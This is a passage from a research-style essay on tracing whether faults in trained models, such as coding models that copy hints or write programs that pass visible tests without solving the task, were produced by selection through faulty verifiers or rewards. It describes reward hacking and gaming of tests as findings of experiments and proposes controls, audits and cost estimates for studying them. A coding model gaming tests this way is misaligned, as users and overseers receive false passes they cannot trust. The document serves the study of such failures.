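The agreement between seeds makes drift during GRPO an unlikely explanation. But all five runs started from the same checkpoint, so they count as only one test of how the starting model affects the result. A second checkpoint, which was trained on a different mixture but had also learned from copied hints, showed the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2 to 0.5 percent.

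The audited runs only approximate a test with a repaired score, because the faulty verifier kept rewarding hacks while the correction actively made them less probable. The results show that information about correctness can prevent the fault, even when audits cover only a quarter of accepted answers. They don't show how common copying would have been if the verifier had merely stopped rewarding it. A run with a complete verifier and another with random rewards would have helped to answer this.

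### When the candidates are models

An engineer can trace ancestry in population-based training because each replacement copies one model's weights over another's. Xu and colleagues' method saves a learner's weights, settings, score and running time at each evaluation. If the program also records which model was copied at every replacement, the engineer can find the earliest saved model with the fault and check whether the later cases descend from it.

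The engineer should measure the fault in every initial model, since one founder may have had it already. The score to repair may be the validation score, which decides which models the program copies, or the reward, which trains each model. Changing them one at a time shows which kind of selection mattered. For the random control, the program should choose donors and recipients at random but keep the number and timing of replacements the same. Each repetition should train a whole new population, because learners that copy one another are not independent runs.

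When the candidates are answers, the record should include the rejected ones, with their prompts, scores and the version of the model that wrote them. No answer has an identifiable parent, but an engineer can measure how much the faulty answers contributed to the fault by removing them from the accepted set and training the model again. For a single round, the engineer can also rescore the saved answers with a repaired verifier. With several rounds, the engineer has to sample new answers after the first, because a model trained with the repaired verifier would have written different ones.

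### Costs, missing records and mixed causes

Comparing the original score, a repaired score and random retention with five seeds each takes fifteen training runs. One population in Xu and colleagues' main experiments took 2,112 processor-hours, so fifteen populations would take almost 32,000. Developers can try the tests on a smaller model first, but it may be unable to produce the fault or may link it to different traits.

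Records are often incomplete. A program may delete rejected answers, and a company that builds on another developer's model may not have the model's earlier checkpoints. Even with complete records, the answers must still be judged independently, which is difficult. In Zhang's first trial audit, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on defects in the tests. In the second, Zhang overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong.

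Developers also often combine several scores, such as tests, a preference model and a penalty for long answers. Repairing one score may have no visible effect if another still rewards the fault. Testing every combination of three scores, each either original or repaired, takes eight versions of the training, or forty runs if each version uses five seeds. When training has several stages, a fault present before reinforcement learning may be an adaptation to the score used in an earlier stage, so developers have to specify which stage they are asking about.

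A fault can also have several causes, and their effects may not simply add together. In the coding company's case, the base model produced the first faulty programs and the visible tests made them common. If either cause had been missing, the fault might never have become a problem, so it would be misleading to attribute 4 points to the base model and 26 to selection as if each had acted alone. The tests for selection are better at showing how much the fault would change if the company altered one cause and left the others in place.

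Evidence that a fault was selected is not evidence that the model pursues a goal. Selection can favour black moths without any moth trying to be black. A coding model may likewise have learned a faulty method that happens to pass the visible tests, without having any goal of passing them. Many of the false passes in Zhang's experiment looked like real attempts to solve the problem. An engineer could look for a goal by changing the tests so that the old method fails, then checking whether the model finds another way to pass without solving the problem. If it did so across many unfamiliar kinds of test, that would be some evidence of a goal, though a large collection of learned tricks could produce similar results.
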